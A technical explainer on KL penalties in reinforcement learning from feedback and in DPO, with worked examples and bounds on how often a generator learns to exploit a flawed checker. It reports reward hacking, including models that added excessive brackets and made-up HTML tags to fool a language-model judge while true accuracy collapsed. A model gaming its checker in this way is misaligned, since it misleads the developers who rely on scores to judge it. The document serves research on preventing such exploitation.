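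The reading helps explain why the KL term is included. Without it, there is no prior, and the best generator writes only the highest-scoring output. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any division of probability among them is equally good, including always writing the same one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect checker, because writing even a good second-best output lowers the average score. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation and code. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the KL term opposes this pressure without removing it, so its strength needs careful tuning.

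The checker's mistakes also count as evidence, so an undeserved four-point lead over another output has the same effect on the posterior as a deserved one. β determines how strong the evidence is, so choosing a small β amounts to treating the checker as very reliable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

### An exploit with a very high score

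Suppose that the reference model writes good text 90% of the time, poor text 9.99% of the time and an exploit 0.01% of the time. The checker gives them scores of 1, 0 and 5. The true quality of good text is 1, and that of poor text and the exploit is zero, so the share of good text is also the average true quality. The formula gives these optima:

| β | Good text | Poor text | Exploit | Mean score | KL (nats) |
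|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 95.5% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 1.1% | 24.6% | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 28.9% | 0.3% | 70.8% | 3.83 | 5.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | <0.1% | 99.9% | 5.00 | 9.19 |

At β = 1 the constraint works well. Optimisation replaces more than half of the poor text with good text, and the exploit is still rare, although it becomes 58 times as common. The share of good text peaks at 95.6% when β is about 0.91. Below that value the generator is over-optimised, and below about 0.60 its true quality is worse than the reference model's. The mean score doesn't reveal this decline, because it rises throughout the table as β falls. At β = 0.5 the mean score is 1.97, more than twice the reference model's, and the exploit accounts for 1.23 of those points.

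In Bayesian terms, the reference model gives prior odds of 9,000 to 1 in favour of good text over the exploit. At β = 0.5, the exploit's four-point lead counts as evidence of e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1, in its favour, so good text is still ahead by about 3 to 1. At β = 0.25, the evidence grows to about 8.9 million to 1, which puts the exploit ahead by about 990 to 1.

The exploit overtakes good text where the prior odds and the evidence cancel:

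$$\beta=\frac{5-1}{\log(0.9/0.0001)}=\frac{4}{9.105}\approx 0.44$$

In this formula, the crossover depends directly on the score difference but only logarithmically on the exploit's rarity. Making the exploit 100 times rarer would lower the crossover only to 0.29. If the checker gave the exploit 10 points instead of 5, the crossover would rise to 0.99, and β = 1 would barely keep good text ahead.

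Past the crossover, the exploit takes over quickly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a sufficient condition for this kind of takeover, in a study of how reinforcement learning settles on a single problem-solving strategy. An option with reference probability ν and a lead of at least Δ over every alternative has a share of at least *s* at the optimum if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\;\ge\;\log\frac{(1-\nu)\,s}{\nu\,(1-s)}$$

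With a lead of 4 and a reference probability of 0.0001, the exploit makes up 95% of outputs once β falls to 0.33. A developer who lowered β from 0.6 to 0.3 to get a higher score would go from a generator about as good as the reference model to one that writes almost nothing but the exploit.

### A limit on the exploit's probability

Using the table requires the exploit's score, which developers rarely know. A KL budget gives a guarantee that holds for any score. Let ε be the exploit's probability under the reference model, *h* its probability under the new generator, and *K* the KL divergence between the two.

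Sort all outputs into two groups, those that use the exploit and those that don't. Merging outputs in this way can only lower a KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality, so

$$K\;\ge\;h\log\frac{h}{\varepsilon}+(1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Separating the terms that contain ε from those that do not gives

$$K\;\ge\;h\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+(1-h)\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}+\left[h\log h+(1-h)\log(1-h)\right]$$

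The middle term is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. The bracket is lowest when *h* is one half, where it equals −log 2. Therefore *K* ≥ *h* log(1/ε) − log 2, and

$$h\;\le\;\frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) uses the same step, including the log 2, to bound how often a decision algorithm has bad luck.

In the example, β = 0.5 gives a KL of 1.754 nats. The bound on the exploit's share is then (1.754 + 0.693)/9.210, or 26.6%, and the actual share is 24.6%. At β = 0.4 the bound is 72.0% and the actual share is 70.8%. The bound is much looser when the KL is small, because log 2 is then far larger than the KL itself. At β = 1, for example, the bound is 8.0% but the actual share is only 0.6%. Solving the two-group inequality numerically gives a tighter limit of about 1.2%. At β = 0.25 the simple bound exceeds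 100%, so it doesn't constrain the share.

The limit on an exploit's final probability falls slowly as its starting probability, ε, gets smaller. With a budget of 5 nats, an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 can reach at most 62%, and for one that starts at one in 100 million, the limit is still 31%. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) finds the same rate, in proportion to 1/log(1/ε), when he compares KL with χ² divergence, a stricter measure. If outputs are divided into exploits and non-exploits, a χ² budget of *C* limits exploits to roughly ε + √(*C*ε), so with *C* = 5 an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 could reach only about 2%.

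Moya and colleagues use a different bound, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in an exploit's probability to √(*K*/2). This bound works better for exploits that are already common. If an exploit starts at 30% and the KL is 0.02 nats, it allows at most 40%, while the logarithmic bound allows 59%. For the rare exploit in the example at β = 0.5, Pinsker's inequality would allow about 94%. Both bounds also hold for averages over many prompts, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same.

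ε is the total probability, under the reference model, of every output that uses the exploit, so the constraint is much stronger against strange strings than against fluent bad habits. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the reference model, Llama 7B-chat. Writing it just 1% of the time would create a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A habit such as ending an answer with self-praise can take countless forms, each very improbable, but with a combined probability of one in a thousand or more. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one of their settings would give no guarantee against such a habit, because at that budget the bound falls below 100% only for exploits rarer than about one in 44,000.

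A KL budget of *K* can also limit how far the score rises. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the gain is at most σ√(2*K*), where σ measures the spread of scores, if very high scores are rare enough under the reference model. Kwa and colleagues show that no such limit holds for heavy-tailed scores, where extreme values are less rare. Even when the limit holds, it applies to the checker's score and does not show how much of the gain is real improvement.

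### A checker that only passes or fails

The exploit in the example wins because the checker scores it above good text. A pass-or-fail checker cannot do this. It gives 1 to everything it accepts, so the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, exp(1/β)/*Z*. If 2% of the reference model's accepted outputs for a prompt are errors, then 2% of the optimum's accepted outputs are errors too, for every β. Only the acceptance rate changes:

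$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}+p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Suppose the checker in the example passed both good text and the exploit but failed poor text. The exploit would make up 0.011% of accepted outputs both before training and at the optimum, even with β close to zero. Capping the graded score at 1 would have the same effect.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL divergence in a way that explains this result. With *p* as the generator's acceptance rate and superscripts marking its outputs within the accepted (+) and rejected (−) groups,

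$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}}_{\text{change in acceptance}}+\;p\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^+\|\pi^+_{\text{ref}})+(1-p)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^-\|\pi^-_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimum keeps accepted outputs in the same proportions as the reference model, because shifting probability among them would raise the KL without earning any reward. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model restricted to accepted outputs, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Training a copy of the reference model on its own accepted outputs targets the same distribution. The filtered model's KL from the reference model is −log *p*_ref, where *p*_ref is the reference model's acceptance rate. For a prompt with 10% acceptance, this is 2.3 nats, and no accepted output becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under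 the reference model.

For a given reference model acceptance rate, any one of the trained model's acceptance rate, β and the KL divergence determines the other two. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% acceptance requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. The KL is 1.76 nats in the first case and 0.37 nats in the second. A single β therefore constrains hard and easy prompts differently.

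*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to shift effort towards hard prompts. It analyses an objective that rewards at least one success in *k* attempts and shows that this objective has the same optimum as ordinary training with a different β for each prompt. Because β is the same for all outputs to a given prompt, accepted errors again keep their share of the accepted outputs.

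The result holds for each prompt separately, but the overall share of accepted outputs that are wrong can still rise. Suppose the reference model passes 90% of the time on an easy prompt, where 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, and 10% of the time on a hard prompt, where half are wrong. Across both prompts, 5.9% of accepted outputs are wrong. As β approaches zero, the generator passes every time on both prompts, and this share rises to 25.5%. Correct answers also become more common, rising from 47% to 74.5% of all outputs. In general, moving towards the optimum raises true quality on a prompt as long as accepted outputs are correct more often than rejected ones. Even a checker that makes many errors can easily meet this condition, so at the exact optimum a pass-or-fail checker is much safer than a graded one that scores an exploit too highly.

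If the checker's mistakes are random, training may even eliminate wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO with a checker that passes every wrong answer with the same fixed probability, and find that wrong answers die out if correct ones pass more often. Runs of Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial noise showed the predicted change from learning to decline when the two pass rates became equal. The same logic applies to the KL optimum, because an answer that passes only some of the time has a lower average score than one that always passes. But this does not help when a systematic flaw makes the checker accept the same wrong answer every time.

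### Why training may not reach the optimum

The formula assumes that training can set each output's probability separately. A real generator uses the same weights for all its outputs, and gradient updates change them in small steps from a limited number of samples. Under a pass-or-fail checker, the objective also does little to keep the error share fixed. When nearly all outputs pass, raising that share from 1% to 50% adds 1.61 nats to the KL divergence. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.016 points, which a rise of 1.6 percentage points in acceptance would offset.

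This still allows exploits that are easier to produce than correct answers. Suppose that on the train puzzles a generator can pass 90% of the time by writing rules, or 99% of the time by listing labels, and that lists make up 1% of the reference model's accepted answers. Switching entirely to lists adds about 4.6 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.046 points at β = 0.01, but raises the reward by 0.09 points. The exact optimum would mostly write rules and pass almost every time, but this generator cannot represent that distribution. Among the distributions it can represent, the one that writes lists scores higher.

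Dymetman demonstrates the effect in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the checker accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The generator chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. Its most reliable way to pass is to repeat one symbol. At β = 0.2, the trained generator produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, and at β = 0.1 it produced 000 alone 97% of the time. The filtered model would have given almost half of its probability to the six accepted sequences that don't repeat a single symbol. All nine accepted sequences were equally valid, but the generator concentrated on 000 because it was easy to produce reliably. An error that the checker accepts can have the same advantage.

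A more capable generator does not remove the problem. Dymetman also tried one that could represent the optimum exactly, but gradient training still collapsed when β was small, because the strong early push towards acceptance moved the generator away from the optimum. In the GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, which has no KL term in its basic form, the initially most common correct approach eventually displaces all the others, whereas the optimum would preserve their proportions. Without a KL penalty, GRPO can also change the balance between correct answers and wrong answers that the checker accepts, as it did in the two-digit task of Moya and colleagues.

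Training can also fail to find an exploit that the optimal generator would write often. In the three-output example at β = 0.25, the optimum puts almost all its probability on the exploit, but the generator has to write the exploit at least once before an update can reinforce it directly. If the exploit's probability stayed at one in 10,000, a run that drew 1,000 outputs for the prompt would have only about a 10% chance of producing it.

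## Applying the constraint in reinforcement learning

Training code can use its sampled estimate of the KL divergence in several ways, and not all of them lead to the optimum calculated above. The version that GRPO made popular has a different optimum, which protects much less against a rare exploit with a very high score.

### One training step

The generator writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the checker scores them. The training code runs each response through both the generator and the reference model. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the generator's probability to the reference model's, then sums these log-ratios over the response.

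Suppose a pass-or-fail checker grades four answers to a mathematics problem, and β is 0.05.

| Answer | Score | Log-ratio | Score minus penalty | Difference from group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.575 |
| Accepted error | 1 | 14 | 0.30 | −0.025 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.325 |
| Rejected | 0 | −2 | 0.10 | −0.225 |

The last column is the *advantage*. The update makes an answer's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Without the penalty, the correct answer and the accepted error would both have an advantage of 0.5, and training would reinforce them equally. With the penalty, the update makes the error slightly less probable.

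On the first step the generator and the reference model are usually identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect. If the checker accepts an error, the penalty starts to counteract it only after training has made that error more common.

### The limit on each update

PPO and GRPO also limit how far a single update can move the generator. This limit refers to a recent snapshot, the version of the generator that wrote the current batch. The GRPO objective in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) contains both. For a response with advantage *A*, it is

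$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here π_old is the snapshot and ε is typically about 0.2. Once the ratio ρ leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the advantage favours, the first term stops rewarding further movement. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that this clipping applies to the distance from the snapshot, while the KL term applies to the distance from the reference model.

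Clipping does not prevent slow drift, because the snapshot moves along with the generator. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 per batch, it grows about 9,100-fold in 50 batches, so a token that started at 0.01% could pass 90% without any single update leaving the permitted range.

Some papers use a KL term for this short-range purpose, so their results can be mistaken for evidence about a fixed reference model. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a small model to reverse sequences of seven symbols, rewarding it only when the whole sequence was right. GRPO ended with an error rate of 14.5%, and removing its KL term raised this to 66.6%. But Kaddour trained the model from scratch, with no separate reference model, and the KL term measured the distance from the snapshot. The result is therefore evidence for limiting the size of each update, but has no bearing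 on how well a fixed reference model restrains exploits.

A "KL budget" can also refer to a single update. *LoGRA* (2026) uses one to control the step size when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Late in training, accuracy was 71.0% with a small budget, 63.4% with one ten times larger and 70.3% with no KL control. The small budget's 0.7-point gain over no control is uncertain because the comparison used two random seeds.

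### Three ways to estimate the divergence

For a token that the generator has sampled, let *r* be the reference model's probability divided by the generator's. The three common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

Suppose the generator gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75.

| | Generator | Reference model | k1 | k2 | k3 |
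|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Token B | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats. k1 and k3 both average to this value, so they are unbiased, while k2 averages slightly too high. k1 is the plain log-ratio from the training step above. It is noisy and can be negative for a single token, even though the divergence never is. k3 is never negative and varies much less here, which explains its popularity. It can still be extreme. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.5 and the generator has reduced that to 0.001, k3 is about 493 on the rare occasions when the generator samples the token.

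### Inside the reward or inside the loss

An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still produce a biased update. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the bias also depends on where the code puts the estimate. RLHF traditionally subtracts the estimate from the checker's score, as in the table of four answers. Lambert notes that GRPO instead adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

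The KL estimate is a fixed number when it is part of the reward, where it raises or lowers a response's advantage. If it is part of the loss instead, the software differentiates it with respect to the generator's weights. The software can't differentiate through the sampling, so the gradient omits how changing the weights changes which outputs the generator writes.

The gradient of the true divergence has two parts:

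$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The second sum is zero because each of its terms equals ∇π(*y*) and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. The first sum is the average of the log-ratio times ∇log π(*y*), which is what k1 estimates when it is placed inside the reward.

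k1 inside the loss gives only the second sum. The reference model's probability is a constant in log π − log π_ref, so it disappears when the software takes the derivative. On average the term provides no constraint at all, however large β is, and merely adds noise.

k3 inside the loss, the GRPO version, does provide a constraint, but a different one. Shah and colleagues show that at each token its average gradient is that of the swapped divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the generator's. k3 inside the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of this swapped divergence, so part of the "penalty" pushes the generator away from the reference model.

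The swapped divergence is a poor defence against rare exploits because it is mainly sensitive to text that the generator has stopped writing. Take the earlier example in which good text, poor text and an exploit score 1, 0 and 5, and treat each output as a single token. The optimum under the swapped penalty is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where *r*(*y*) is again the checker's score and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, the exploit makes up 75.5% of outputs, compared with 0.6% under the original penalty. Making the exploit a million times rarer in the reference model leaves this figure at 75.5%. Only a β above about 4.1 keeps the exploit below 1%. For longer responses the calculation is only a guide, since k3 compares the two models one token at a time on text that the generator has begun.

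The difference matters less with a pass-or-fail checker, because accepted errors keep their original share of the accepted outputs under the swapped penalty too.

k2 has an unexpected advantage here. Its value is biased, but inside the loss its derivative is log(π/π_ref)∇log π, which is correct for a single-token output. Shah and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

### Experiments with k1 and k3

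Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with a checker that compares final answers. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Correct minus swapped | Collapsed |
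| k3 in the loss | Swapped, token by token | Stable |

With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1 (the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about 0.1). When Qwen's training was stable, its accuracy was about the same as without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. The noise the penalty adds probably explains the instability.

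The team then compared the two stable versions, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, after 250 steps. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were 6.2% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 15.9% and 3.7%, respectively. In another test with Qwen, using either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat using k3 in the loss alone.

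Shah and colleagues conclude that k1 in the reward should be the default. The derivation supports this more firmly than the accuracy figures do, because the same β can constrain the generator more in one version than in the other. Scores fell as β rose in both versions, so k3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it constrained the generator more. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence would help show how much this mattered. The tests also measured only correct answers, so they cannot show which version better limits exploitation of the checker.

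Anyone who copies a value of β from another project also needs to know which KL estimator that project used and where it was applied. Common training libraries such as VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL have separate settings for the two.

### Steering the divergence towards a target

A fixed β makes the final divergence hard to predict, since it depends on the scale of the checker's scores and on how easily the generator can raise them. Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target and adjusted β after each batch. If *K_t* is the measured divergence and *K*\* the target, their rule is

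$$e_t=\text{clip}\left(\frac{K_t-K^*}{K^*},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the relative error is 0.5. The rule caps this at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stayed that high, β would double in about 35 batches. The cap prevents one unusual batch from changing β abruptly.

*ARES* (2025), a paper on reasoning with text and images, derives a similar controller from a KL budget, using a moving average of the measured divergence. It also shows that the budget limits how much the average response length can grow. This limit depends on how often the reference model writes very long responses, so the limit is weakest where padding was common before training.

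A controller of this kind also lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target. The divergence then tends to rise to the target, even if the extra score comes from an exploit. The controller normally uses the average divergence over prompts, so a target of 6 nats allows a divergence of 60 nats on a tenth of the prompts if the divergence on the rest is zero.

### Resetting the reference model

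In a long training run, the divergence can keep growing as the generator learns, but a pass-or-fail score cannot exceed 1. Near the optimum for a given β, the penalty cancels the remaining incentive to improve, and learning stops. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up RL* that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss and that updates became smaller. They responded with *reference resets*, which replace the reference model with a recent copy of the generator and clear the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The measured divergence then returns to zero.

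The NVIDIA team trained the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in eight successive runs with β = 0.0001, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Scores on a set of programming problems fell sharply when they extended the first run, but validation scores kept improving when they instead reset and continued with the same settings. The final model gained about 15% on mathematics, 14% on code and 55% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the original model had put its answers in the wrong tags and failed even easy puzzles.

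These final gains do not measure the effect of the resets alone, because the later runs also changed the data, the reward and the number of responses per prompt. The comparison at the end of the first run is cleaner, but the reference model and the optimiser changed at the same time. With β = 0.0001, a penalty inside the reward would subtract only 0.01 points for a divergence of 100 nats. Liu and colleagues instead put k3 inside the loss, where its effect is harder to judge, but the fresh optimiser may still have produced much of the recovery.

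A reset also removes the anchor to the original model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if each round of training reaches its optimum, *i* rounds produce the same generator as a single round with β/*i*. The effect is large in the three-output example with β = 1 and the original form of the penalty.

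| Round | Exploit | KL from current reference | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 24.6% | 0.72 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 94.7% | 1.14 | 8.52 |

The developers never change β, and the divergence in the training log stays close to 1 nat while the exploit spreads from almost no outputs to nearly all of them. Anyone who uses resets should therefore also track the divergence from the original model, and should audit the generator before making it the new reference. Otherwise the exploit becomes part of the reference, and the penalty then discourages the generator from dropping it.

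Resets can work better than this calculation suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts against a reward model. A separate, larger reward model replaced people in labelling the training pairs and judging the results. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Lowering β did not produce the same gains in Pythia 1B, so the resets must have changed the course of training as well as the strength of the penalty. The team attributes the gains to long rounds settling in regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the score and where the reward model is more accurate.

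The advantage did not carry over to a second task. On general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty.

### Dropping the penalty in RLVR

Many RLVR recipes omit the KL term. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes reasoning training with GRPO "excluding the KL loss term", and its objective for web-search and coding agents has no such term either. The report doesn't explain why. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 also removed the penalty, while the Kimi Team kept it in a 2025 model to keep training stable.

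Some of the reasons for removing the KL penalty are practical. The reference model takes up memory and has to process every response. At two bytes per parameter, a reference model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, reports that the generator and the reference model together did not fit into the memory of the team's two H100 processors, so the team trained without the penalty and relied on clipping.

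Others object that the penalty holds back learning, because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length, and that a reliable checker makes the penalty less necessary. *GLM-4.5* describes a training set-up that fits this view, in which a program can check the answers and the later stage uses only problems with verified solutions. Some of Shah and colleagues' results also support removing the penalty. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the version without a penalty did best.

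Liu and colleagues reply that the argument about distance applies mainly to base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, and they kept a small penalty to preserve variety. In their tests without a penalty or another countermeasure, the generator's outputs quickly became very similar, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from. Adding a penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did raising the upper clipping limit. A theoretical paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), finds that outputs lose variety without a KL term, as Rad and colleagues found in their model of GRPO. Its analysis keeps a very small β to avoid this.

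The penalty can also help when training is asynchronous, meaning that a slightly outdated copy of the generator writes the responses to avoid leaving hardware idle. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 asynchronously on an arithmetic puzzle. Training became unstable without a penalty, but a penalty with β = 0.005 kept it stable, whether it used k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

The case for the penalty is strongest where the checker is easy to exploit, though none of these arguments is about exploits. Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using either a rule or a language-model judge to check the answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

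| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when it trained without a penalty. In the judged runs without a penalty, models added excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge. The difference for the smaller model under the judge is within the variation between its three runs, and each of the larger model's figures comes from a single run. But the larger model's fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is too large to dismiss as noise, and it fits the earlier calculation for graded checkers.

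These results suggest deciding separately for each checker whether to use the penalty. Even within the same project, a developer might drop it on problems with a well-tested rule and keep it on those that a judge grades. A developer who drops the penalty can still measure the KL divergence. The training code can save a sample of responses with their probabilities under the generator, and the reference model can compute its own probabilities for them later, when the generator is no longer in memory.

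## Applying the constraint in DPO

DPO doesn't estimate the KL divergence. Its loss compares the generator with the reference model only on pairs of outputs that the checker has already ranked. Under the right conditions, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but those conditions usually don't hold with a fixed checker.

### From the optimum to a loss

The formula for the KL-constrained optimum turns a score into a generator. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to turn a generator into a score:

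$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is easy to calculate for any given output. The second is not, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible output for the prompt. To get rid of it, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences in which the chance that output *a* beats output *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

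$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An output that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores four points higher wins 98% of the time. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) appears in both scores and cancels when we subtract one from the other. We can compute the remaining terms from the two models' probabilities.

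DPO then puts the generator in training, π, in place of π\* and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For a winner *w* and a loser *l*, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid x)}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios, in nats. The quantity β log(π/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, serves as the reward model.

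### Pairs labelled by a fixed checker

With a fixed checker, the higher-scoring output in each pair is the winner. The developers can draw two or more outputs per prompt from the reference model, and after training they may repeat this with the new generator. In *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on research agents, the starting model attempted each task several times. The developers paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, which gave four pairs per task. They then dropped every pair whose winner did not score strictly higher, which left about 21,000 pairs.

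This procedure discards the size of the gap between the checker's two scores. A pair where an exploit scores 5 and good text scores 1 gets the same label as a pair where good text scores 1 and poor text scores 0. With a pass-or-fail checker, every usable pair needs one pass and one fail. A correct answer and an error the checker accepts both pass, so no pair trains the generator to prefer the correct answer over the error.

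Rare exploits seldom enter the data. If one in 10,000 outputs is an exploit, sampling two outputs for each of 10,000 prompts yields about two exploits. Sampling eight per prompt and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring yields about eight, all as the preferred output, because exploits get the highest scores. A generator trained on offline pairs therefore mostly learns the checker's common mistakes, such as giving longer outputs higher scores.

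### The effect of β on one pair

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(l\mid x)\big]$$

Each update raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, and the weight σ(−βΔ) shrinks as the gap widens.

| Gap Δ (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
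| 10 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |

At a gap of 20 nats, the pair still has a noticeable influence at β = 0.1 but almost none at β = 0.5. That gap is modest for long text. Two 100-token summaries reach it if the log-probability of each token moves by 0.1 on average, up in the winner and down in the loser.

β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a larger β pushes harder at the start, when the weight is one half for every pair, and lets go sooner. The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the method without it could make the model's text degenerate.

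Papers define β differently. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) weights the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker constraint.

### Labels that never vary

The weight in the table gets very small but never reaches zero. Whether the gap stops growing depends on the labels. If *a* beats *b* 98% of the time, the comparisons *b* wins pull the gap back, and it settles at the value that matches 98%. If *a* always wins, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

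*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how the KL constraint can fail. Suppose there are two possible outputs, the reference model writes each half the time, and the first is always preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first output's score must then exceed the second's by an infinite amount. Dividing this difference by β still leaves it infinite, so the optimal generator never writes the second output, however large β is.

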